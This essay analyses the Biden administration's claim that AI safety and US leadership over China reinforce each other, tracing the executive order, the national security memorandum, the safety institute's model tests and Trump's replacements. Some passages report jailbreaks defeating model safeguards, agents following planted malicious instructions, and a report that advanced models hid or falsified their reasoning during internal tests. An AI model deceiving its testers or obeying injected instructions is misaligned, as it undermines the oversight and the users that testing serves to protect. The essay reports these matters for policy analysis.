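# The Biden administration's claim that AI safety and US leadership over China reinforce each other

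## What the administration claimed and which policies carried the claim

Between 2022 and January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration held that two of its aims for artificial intelligence (AI), making it safe and keeping the United States ahead of China, supported each other. An obvious objection is that tests and rules take time, so a rival who skips them may catch up. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made the fullest public case for the claim in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington on 24 October 2024. In it he announced that Biden had signed National Security Memorandum 25 (the memorandum), a directive that turned the claim into orders for federal agencies.

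### The policies in order

The administration addressed competition with China first. In September 2022 Sullivan gave a speech on keeping as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, and in October the government restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that train AI. Ben Buchanan, who joined Biden's White House in 2021 and later became special adviser on AI, discussed both in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He was proud that the government had acted on chips before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew public attention to AI.

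Safety measures followed in 2023. From July, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments on safe development, and fifteen had done so by November, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Two days later, in London, Vice President Kamala Harris announced initiatives including the AI Safety Institute (the institute), a government body for testing advanced models. The memorandum came a year later. Donald Trump succeeded Biden on 20 January 2025.

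The White House's executive order (a president's instruction to the federal government) *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set out eight principles, which covered areas such as safety, competition, workers' rights and privacy. Its firmest requirement for companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report to the Department of Commerce its training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it guarded them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. The reporting rule did not require a company to hold back a model that tested badly, as long as it disclosed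 the results.

### The memorandum

Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) because his executive order had called for it. The memorandum sets three objectives: the United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI; the government must harness powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards; and it must continue to work with allies to build an international framework for governing AI.

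The orders to agencies were organized by the same objectives. Those for the first covered visas for skilled foreigners, computing facilities, protection against foreign spies, and the testing of models. For the second, agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, list their high-impact uses of AI each year, and follow a new framework of forbidden uses and minimum precautions. The third required a strategy for promoting international norms. Nearly all of these orders bound the government, not the companies, whose participation in the institute's tests remained voluntary.

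In section 1(f), Biden warned that the government must use AI with "responsible speed" and must ensure that American AI is safe, secure and trustworthy, or it would risk "losing ground to strategic competitors". He therefore treated unsafe AI, as well as slow adoption, as a way to fall behind.

The second passage, section 3.3(a), concerns testing. The White House said that building the means to test AI and reduce its risks would be "essential to realizing AI's positive potential and to preserving United States AI leadership". It gave little support for this strong claim. It relied on the generalisation that in many fields the United States had led both in new capabilities and in the tests, standards and norms behind their adoption around the world. It did not name any of these fields or say whether the standards helped to produce the lead or merely came with it.

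### What became of the order and the memorandum

Trump revoked the executive order in his first week, Government Technology reported. On 23 January 2025 he signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on the premise that continued leadership requires AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also required officials to review every action taken under the old order, according to the text in Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The review covered the memorandum, whose first sentence describes it as fulfilling the revoked order.

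The memorandum nonetheless survived for more than a year. Over six months after leaving office, Sullivan said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that the Trump administration "has not discarded" it. That was true at the time, but on 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance".

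In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House justified the change by saying that Biden's memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. The second charge is hard to reconcile with section 4.1 of the memorandum, which told procurement officials to make it easier for inexperienced companies to compete, so that agencies would have a wide range of systems to choose from. Procurement may have fallen short of that in practice.

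Observers disagree about how sharp the break was. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) compares Trump's June 2026 directives with the free hand he had first given the companies, and sees a more cautious stance. The two articles use different starting points, and the directive partly supports both. Its first pillar is faster adoption with fewer barriers, while its third requires testing and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Trump thus rejected Biden's reasoning but kept much of the practice, at least for the government's own military and intelligence systems.

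### What "safety" and "leadership" meant

Biden's officials used "safety" broadly. Section 7 of the memorandum defines AI safety as the ways people limit harm from the "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior" of AI. Its list of risks for the institute to test includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", meaning AI that acts on its own. Testers were also to look at privacy, discrimination and bias where appropriate. The executive order had covered the same risks, including models that might escape human control by deceiving people. The National (2023) reported Harris's call in London to tackle the "full spectrum" of threats. She argued that the harm would "feel existential" to someone wrongly imprisoned because of faulty facial recognition.

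The memorandum defines "security" separately from "safety," as protecting AI systems, including their training data and models, against attack and theft. The two terms often appear together, but a company can keep its model weights fully secure and still release a dangerous model.

This breadth matters because the link with China is much easier to argue for some kinds of safety than for others. Checking whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is clearly national security work. Checking it for bias in hiring may be just as worthwhile, but it affects the contest with China only indirectly, through public trust. Trump's officials presumably had this second kind of work in mind when they wrote of ideological mandates. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* also identifies the protection of human rights, civil rights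 and privacy as the old memorandum's emphasis, and dismisses the new directive's promises to protect them as "lip service".

The administration's definition of "leadership" creates a different problem. In the executive order, Biden declared that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and also means pioneering safeguards. The memorandum similarly states that success will depend partly on leading in "effective global norms". If leading in safety is part of what leadership means, then safety work adds to leadership by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim. Testing the claim requires a definition of leadership that excludes safety.

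Buchanan supplies one. In the ChinaTalk interview he divided the competition with China into three contests:

- making the best models, where American companies' computing power helps most;
- spreading AI through the world and winning the global market, developing countries included;
- putting AI to use in national security.

A country can win one of these contests and lose another. Buchanan's example was the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War and the Germans used to overrun Europe in the Second. He feared that Americans would likewise invent the technology and others would learn to fight with it. Sullivan's speech had already touched on all three contests: American companies' lead in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), their rivalry with Huawei for customers abroad, and the need to deploy AI in defence faster than America's rivals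 do. In 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that the United States was ahead in frontier AI but "behind the curve" in national security use.

### Three strengths of claim

Officials made different versions of the claim, the weakest being that AI safety does not harm the US lead. Harris made a claim of this kind in London on 1 November 2023, in the speech quoted in the White House's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*. She rejected "the false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation, and added that "we can and we must do both". It may be possible to do both even if each hinders the other somewhat. She was also talking in that sentence about innovation in general, not the race with China.

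A stronger version of the claim is that safety itself strengthens the US lead. Sullivan said in October 2024 that security and trustworthiness "will actually enable us to move faster, not slow us down", though he admitted that the point was "a little bit counterintuitive". Section 3.3(a) of the memorandum goes at least as far, since it describes testing as essential to keeping the lead.

Biden signed the strongest version of the claim, which is that safety and US leadership each help the other. Section 1(f) states both halves in consecutive sentences. The first is that neglecting safety could make the country lose ground to its competitors, and the second is that losing its technological edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". Section 3(a) supports the second half by adding that American leadership lets like-minded countries work together against misuse and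 accidents.

In his own speech, however, Sullivan acknowledged a "healthy tension" between the government's goals. American technology companies had given the country a real national security lead, he said, and the government wanted to extend it while also ensuring fair competition, protecting privacy and civil rights, and making sure advanced AI was safe. He thought the government could manage this tension if it was honest about it, but the phrase is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety always speeds things up. The directives contain similar concessions. Biden's executive order promised to address the risks of AI "without unduly reducing its benefits", which allows for some reduction. The memorandum told agencies to set up waivers for high-impact uses, to balance precautions against the need to use AI in critical missions, which implies that precautions can slow the work.

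Officials seem to have believed that the right safety measures would, on balance, help US leadership. Whether that is true depends on the particular measure and its drawbacks, so the claim may hold for some policies but not others.

### Three arguments behind the claim

No official set out the reasoning step by step, so the premises below are reconstructed from the speeches and directives, with the unstated steps filled in.

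The adoption argument holds that trusted AI is used sooner:

1. People are slow to use AI when they cannot tell how safe or reliable it is.
2. Testing and common standards let them tell.
3. The time that users gain through this confidence exceeds the time that testing takes.
4. The country whose armed forces and customers take up AI sooner stays ahead in military use and in the world market.
5. So testing helps the United States to stay ahead in those two contests.

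The security argument concerns threats and theft:

1. Frontier models can help attackers, or soon will, and foreign states are trying to steal them.
2. Testing reveals dangerous abilities before release, and good security keeps the weights out of rivals' hands.
3. Companies and agencies act on what they learn, in time to matter.
4. A rival who cannot copy American models has to build its own, which takes longer.
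5. So this work protects the country and preserves its lead in the best models.

The time argument runs in the other direction, from the lead to safety:

1. Developers with a rival close behind are tempted to cut corners.
2. Export controls on chips, together with investment at home, keep American models well ahead of Chinese ones.
3. With that margin, American companies can take more care and still stay in front, and their government has more say over the world's rules.
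4. They do in fact use the margin in this way.
5. So a lead in the best models makes AI safer.

The argument in each list depends heavily on the third premise, which officials did the least to support. The time argument depends just as heavily on its fourth. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best argument for building a lead in computing power was that it "buys us time", and that the country would get "zero points" if it wasted that time. He was answering a question about defence and intelligence, so he meant using the time for military adoption. A government could follow his advice fully and still spend none of the time on safety.

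The arguments are also less closely connected than the phrase "reinforce each other" suggests. If the adoption argument is correct, the result is a lead in military use and world markets, but the time argument starts from a lead in the best models. Connecting the two requires a further premise, such as that sales abroad pay for better models at home. The security argument does conclude with a lead in the best models, but it relies on its premises about theft. Testing a model for dangerous abilities may protect the public well without changing the gap between American and Chinese models.

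## The argument that trusted AI is adopted faster

On 24 October 2024, Sullivan told an audience of officers and officials who would have to use AI that America could have the best models and still "lose because we didn't put it on the field". He said people hold back because "uncertainty breeds caution". He expected the memorandum's framework of precautions, such as human oversight, to remove that uncertainty so that officials would stop hesitating.

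Sullivan also argued that the United States could not lead the world if people outside the government did not trust its systems. He therefore wanted standards for evaluating AI, tests of the most advanced models before release, and ways to mark AI-generated content. He warned that a country that chose Chinese digital services might find it expensive to reverse that choice.

In November 2024 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department housed the institute, gave a shorter version of the argument at a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. TIME quoted her as saying, "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation." In her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, she added that safety work also avoids the risk of burdensome regulation later. Her argument ends with innovation, which Chinese companies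 can enjoy too. To conclude that it gives the US a lead, one must also assume that testing raises trust in American AI more than in AI generally.

Both officials also said little about how testing leads to confidence. A test gives people confidence in a system only if the system does well. In the week of Raimondo's speech, the American and British institutes reported that the safeguards on a new Anthropic model could be "routinely circumvented". That result gave readers reason to trust the model less, although it was also a reason to trust the testers more.

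### The railway analogy

Sullivan cited the early railways as a historical example, saying that safety standards had let trains run faster. Buchanan expanded on the example in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. Buchanan said crashes had put people off the railways until companies adopted air brakes, signals that kept trains apart, and standard track widths.

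The engineering supports them. On early freight trains, men stopped the moving cars by turning hand brakes from the roofs. George Westinghouse's 1869 air brake let the engineer stop them from the locomotive. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) describes the automatic version, in which the engineer released air from a pipe running along the train, and the fall in pressure let compressed air stored on each car push the brakes on. If the train broke in two, the pipe lost pressure and the brakes came on by themselves. An old railway textbook, excerpted in Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*, calls fast passenger trains "absolutely unsafe" without them.

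The order of events supports Sullivan's argument less well. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald 1993), a Federal Railroad Administration history, says the greatest period of American railway building began around the end of the Civil War, when everyone could see that trains were fast and cheap. Safety often came second to profit. As Buchanan said, press coverage of wrecks frightened many Americans into refusing to travel by train, but the network still grew at a frantic pace.

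Air brakes spread faster on passenger trains than on freight trains. Railways had fitted them to nearly all their passenger trains by about 1877, long before any federal law required it, but in 1889 fewer than 8% of freight cars had automatic air brakes. Usselman attributes the difference partly to the exchange of freight cars between companies, which meant that a railway could not simply re-equip its own trains. Also, on a long freight train the brake pressure fell at the front well before it fell at the rear, a fault Westinghouse did not fix until 1887.

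Automatic couplers, which saved workers from stepping between moving cars to join them, needed the same kind of agreement. The car builders' association discussed couplers and put off a decision year after year, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*.

Some railroads adopted safety equipment before Congress required it. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75% to 80% of its freight cars, according to Stanford University's *Corporate and Business Organization*. Usselman notes that common ownership made it easier for the western lines to act together. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, finds that railways began to install the new brakes and couplers after 1888 because they expected the equipment to improve productivity as well as safety.

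Congress then required the equipment by law. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 (*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*) gave companies until January 1898 to fit automatic couplers to cars used between states, and to put power brakes on enough cars for the engineer to control the train. The fine was $100 per violation. Regulators extended the deadline to August 1900. McDonald's figures imply that coupling accidents injured about 49 of every thousand trainmen in 1893 and about 11 in 1908.

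The railways had generally opposed such laws, partly because they expected the laws to harm efficiency. That fear looks exaggerated in hindsight, but Sullivan's account is also too optimistic. Usselman cites research showing that air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did.

The history of railroad safety is mildly discouraging for a voluntary scheme. Railroads acted sooner to protect paying passengers than to protect brakemen, whose deaths cost them little. Aldrich reports that around 1900 families received compensation for only about half of workers killed on the job, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. AI companies likewise have good commercial reasons to check that a model gives customers reliable answers, but weaker ones to check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, since most of the victims would not be their customers. Voluntary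 testing is therefore likely to work best for the kind of safety that sells products, and a law may be needed for the rest.

The delay over freight brakes also counts against legislating too early. A law passed in 1880 would have forced companies to buy a brake that did not yet work well on long trains. Raimondo admitted that the science of testing AI was not yet good enough, which is a reasonable argument for starting with voluntary tests but a weaker one for keeping them voluntary.

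### Consumers and foreign customers

If people used AI only once they trusted it, wary countries would be slow to adopt it. Japan's experience is consistent with this. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each gained 15.5 percentage points in their share of Japanese users within a year, and that trust rose along with use. However, Morning Consult found that Americans were becoming more negative about AI even as they found more uses for it. ChatGPT and Gemini each passed a billion users worldwide in 2026 without first gaining the American public's trust.

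Many people seem able to use AI and worry about it at once. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found excitement and nervousness almost equally common, often in the same people. Attitudes had changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, although the technology had changed a great deal. In New Zealand, 57% of workers saw time savings for themselves, but only 39% of the public trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data.

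Trying a chatbot takes little time or money, and someone who gets a bad answer can check it or give up. Trust matters more when a mistake has serious consequences and is hard to notice.

Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret. Morning Consult found high trust across much of Africa, South America and Asia, and distrust concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Southeast Asians as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. But this enthusiasm has other explanations. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) links excitement about AI to how people see their country's economy. Familiarity also differs between countries. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States told the Pew Research Center that they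 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Even in Japan, people may have come to trust AI by using it.

Testing may also fail to address what worries people. In New Zealand, 58% of workers expected AI to make the job market worse, and tests for dangerous abilities will not reassure them about that. In her speech, Raimondo acknowledged workers' fear for their jobs before she discussed the institute. Sullivan had come to a similar view by October 2026, when he spoke at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), he wanted policymakers to offer the public a plan to make AI safe and share its gains broadly.

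Foreign buyers also consider price. At the same event, Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, described how China takes a technology, builds it at scale and sells it very cheaply around the world. He cited 5G networks, drones and solar panels, and saw the same strategy in China's open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If he is right, a developing country might trust an American model more and still choose a Chinese one. Sullivan's point about trust abroad may hold only for buyers who can afford the more trusted model, or for uses such as health records and government data, where the harm from a cheap system could outweigh the savings.

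### Military and intelligence agencies

The adoption argument is more plausible inside government. Buchanan told Klein that the United States collects far more satellite images than its analysts can look at, and that AI could pick out the important ones for human review. An analyst who relies on such a system never sees the images it wrongly passes over, so she needs to know beforehand how often it misses a ship or a missile launcher, which a good test can measure. Her superiors, who will answer for a failure, have even more reason to wait for such a test.

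But doubt about safety is only one possible cause of delay, and Sullivan mentioned others in the same speech. Agencies needed better ways to work with unfamiliar suppliers, including AI companies. General-purpose models cost much more to train and run than older, narrower systems, so he urged agencies to share computing resources. Buchanan added that the Defense Department had understood most earlier breakthroughs, such as radar and GPS, because it had paid for them, an advantage it lacked with AI.

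Others blame the rules themselves. In early 2025, people working in or advising the Trump administration told Klein that the government had too many regulations and too many rounds of consultation between agencies to use AI quickly enough. On that view, Biden's framework would have added to the delay, and Trump made the same complaint in his directive of June 2026.

The two diagnoses call for different remedies, and neither side produced measurements to decide between them. Sullivan did not name any system that an agency had put off using for lack of confidence in it. One could compare how long agencies took to adopt similar systems before and after the framework, but Trump replaced the framework in less than two years. Both sides could be partly right. A clear test for image analysis would probably save time, but agencies would probably lose time if a tool that drafts routine memos had to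 go through a long approval process.

### Models that seem too dangerous to release

Sullivan's reasoning works best for a system that is safe but that people are unsure about, and is weaker if the system really is dangerous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates and said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

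Part of the problem is how developers check such models. They have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version. A reassuring test result is worth less if the model can mislead the testers. The railway analogy fails here because a test only measures a danger, and researchers have not yet found a reliable equivalent of the air brake, which physically stops a train.

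Some insiders told Mills the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

In this case safety work delays adoption, perhaps for a long time. The argument therefore holds only for systems that pass testing or that developers can repair quickly, and only if testing saves more time by reducing hesitation than it takes. If the company keeps a failed model in-house, it may still have the best model in the world, but the armed forces and foreign customers will not be using it. The United States could then lead in AI capability without leading in adoption.

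A company that holds back a dangerous model could still help adoption in the long run, because it may prevent a disaster that would turn voters against the whole technology. Klein raised the example of nuclear power, where a series of accidents, most of which killed few people, frightened the public so badly that governments regulated the industry until its supporters thought it had been "strangled in the crib". He offered this as a warning about overregulation, but it is an equally good reason to prevent accidents, since they led to the regulation.

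Raimondo's speech leaves open who should make that decision. "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released," she said. Taken literally, that would require a developer to wait whenever the evidence was unclear. But later in the speech she said the institute, whose tests were voluntary, "is not a regulator". It could advise a company to wait but could not force it to. At the same meeting Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported mandatory testing but urged governments to be careful about how they did it.

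Her principle and her institution could be compatible if companies always held back models they could not show to be safe, but some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit first.

### Vance, Cruz and the replies

Vice President JD Vance rejected the Biden administration's outlook at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In the passage Klein played to Buchanan, Vance complained that conferences on new technology tend to be "too self-conscious, too risk-averse", and said AI required the opposite. Klein saw the speech as a sign of a new culture in government, in which officials would rather move fast and repair the damage than move slowly to avoid it.

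The case for fixing problems after release has considerable merit. Huge numbers of consumers took up AI without waiting for anyone to certify it, and a useful medical or scientific tool does no good while it awaits approval. But while the policy is sensible for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, it is a poor one for a model that helps to start an epidemic or that its developers cannot shut down.

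Buchanan replied that safety and opportunity are not fundamentally in tension, and that "the right amount" of safety action produces speed. He conceded that governments can overreach and choke a technology. His phrase makes the claim hard to refute but also rather empty, because any rule that slows things down can be dismissed afterwards as the wrong amount. He was more persuasive about the burden on companies. He said some chief executives estimated that sharing their safety test results, as the executive order required, took one day of an employee's work. Such a small burden is unlikely to have held American AI back, or to have done much to speed it up.

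Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has argued for US leadership more bluntly, saying that if there are to be killer robots, they should be American rather than Chinese. The Harvard Crimson reported that Sullivan disagreed and saw no difference between the two. Cruz is right to care about the difference if the robots reliably obey orders, because it then matters a great deal who gives the orders. Sullivan has a point if nobody can control them, since the country they came from would matter little to the people they endanger.

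Sullivan still believed in October 2026 that guardrails could help speed innovation. In military use, they would have to ensure that weapons follow orders, as Cruz's robot illustrates. A commander gains little from fielding a weapon before the enemy does if it may not obey.

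## Company commitments and government testing of new models

To find dangerous models and keep them from thieves, the Biden administration needed help from the companies that built them. In July 2023 no AI law compelled the companies to give it, so officials asked for promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to:

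- test their models before release, partly with independent experts;
- share what they learned about risks with each other, governments and researchers;
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
- help outsiders to find and report weaknesses;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- study harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
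- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Companies faced no penalty for breaking their voluntary commitments. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than the best of the time, as Tim Fist pointed out in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. That exempted OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model. Fist's colleague Paul Scharre called the commitments a valuable first step but said they had to lead to binding rules.

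Safety and competition with China overlap most clearly in the promise to protect model weights. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it and can then train away its safeguards. Training such a model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023. The same security measures hinder both a criminal who wants a hacking tool and a Chinese laboratory that wants to catch up. The White House later warned in section 3.2 of the memorandum that foreign states had used research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking to obtain American work.

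However, companies already had a commercial reason to guard their model weights, which were expensive. Their promise to protect them made a difference only if it led them to spend more on security than they otherwise would have, enough to stop a foreign intelligence service as well as an ordinary thief. It also left them free to give their weights away, since they had agreed to release them only "when intended" and after considering the risks. Scharre called this a "gaping hole". Meta had just released the weights of its Llama 2 model, so a Chinese laboratory could download them without stealing anything. Within a day of the release, someone had put an uncensored version online.

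Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have had good security, because companies have some reason to keep their defences secret, but outsiders had to take its word for the promise that mattered most to the contest with China. In 2023, Fist had asked for a way to check whether companies were keeping that promise.

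### The institute's first tests

Harris announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. NIST (2023), the standards agency that housed it, said the plan was to combine voluntary measures with better standards and testing. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, defended the voluntary approach in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. She said companies were eager to cooperate because a serious accident could set back the whole industry, and because the government had expertise they lacked, such as the intelligence agencies' knowledge of hacking. The institute could also move quickly because it was not a regulator. Kelly agreed with the interviewer that a bank might use the institute's guidance to question an AI supplier. This would give the guidance some force without a law, at least for the dangers that banks worry about.

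In that July 2024 interview, Kelly said that all the leading developers had committed to work with the institute on testing. The formal agreements that followed in August covered only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The British institute would help give the companies feedback, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). It had more experience and had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June.

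The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each time they had access for a limited period and shared their findings with the company before the public could use the model. They asked it questions, had it carry out tasks with software tools, and compared it with other recent models. The main numbers come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

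| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

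It is hard to judge either model from these results. The American testers found o1 ten points better at hacking than its closest competitor, while the British testers, using different tasks, found it ten points worse. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using software tools, and NIST warned that a better-adapted version might do better. Some gaps are also tiny, such as 32.5% versus 35% on forty challenges, which is a difference of one challenge.

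The biology tests were more informative. Sonnet mostly did worse than human experts on multiple-choice questions about research, but it sometimes beat the experts when testers gave it specialised biology software. A test of the model alone would have understated what a user could do with it. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* called the results on biology and safeguards alarming.

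The institutes also tested Sonnet with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The American team got past the safeguards in most cases using jailbreaks that anyone could find online. NIST added that a company may have other protections against misuse. Its summaries do not mention any change that Anthropic or OpenAI made before release. The summaries came out four weeks after Sonnet and thirteen days after o1, too late to help anyone decide whether to start using the models.

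### The memorandum's testing orders

Biden signed the memorandum two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet. He gave the institute 180 days, until late April 2025, to seek pre-release tests of at least two frontier models. Testers had to check whether a model posed dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and whether it could build and run other models that did. Before the model's release, they had to give the developer and the national security adviser their findings and any suggested fixes.

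All of this depended on "private sector cooperation". The test of o1 fell within the period, but Biden left office three months before it ended. NIST's summary of that test covers only part of his list. It omits chemical weapons, and skill at software engineering is weak evidence of whether a model would do harm unprompted.

Other agencies handled the tests that needed secret information. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The Department of Energy, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, had to develop tests for nuclear and radiological dangers and complete its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. This division of work was sensible because someone without access to nuclear secrets may not know whether a model's answer about a bomb is correct.

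In section 3.3(d), Biden made agencies responsible for testing the AI they would use for national security. So an officer who wanted to use o1 for intelligence analysis could not rely on the institute's tests to show it was suitable. The institute could warn the country about dangers, but it had little direct part in the adoption Sullivan wanted to speed up.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) welcomed the memorandum but called for mandatory requirements instead of voluntary ones. It also warned against a purely competitive approach, arguing that safety would require working with rivals such as China as well as allies.

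### From safety institute to judge of Chinese models

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented this as the same core mission under a new name. In September 2026 Trump said he would officially rename AI "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). By late October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

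The institute still makes voluntary agreements with companies and tests models for threats to national security. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mission as focusing on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. Biden's list also included bias, privacy and models that act on their own. The institute now has to assess rivals' systems, oppose burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

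Between September 2025 and July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published at least five assessments of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks, and one American model cost 35% less for similar work.

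In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

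These figures are useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, but less useful for judging what a determined attacker could do. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledged that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. This is also true of the open-weight OpenAI model in the DeepSeek comparison.

In July 2026 the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for hacking ability. Their report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out a week after the model and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release its weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It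 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tests on flaws in the Chrome browser's software, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

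Comparisons like these could supply the step missing from Raimondo's argument that safety leads to innovation, since a report in which DeepSeek does badly might raise trust in American AI in particular. But foreign buyers have reason to be sceptical when the commerce secretary introduces the results by saying "American AI dominates". The assessment of GLM-5.2 is more convincing because it is less flattering to American AI. Testers found the model potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, and about as good at hacking as an American model released four months earlier.

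Studying Chinese models also fits the security argument, since Americans download them and attackers can use them, but it doesn't make American models safer. A model that answers 8% of openly malicious requests is much better than DeepSeek's but could still help someone do serious harm. Testing a rival's public model is politically easier than testing an American one because it needs no permission from an American company and is unlikely to delay an American release.

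### Secret standards and a refusal

Trump did not abandon the testing of American models. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme in which companies would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before releasing them to trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency would set the classified standard for hacking ability and decide which models met it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outside expert could catch a mistake in these assessments, and proposes that federally funded research centers check them. It notes that this would take more time and money.

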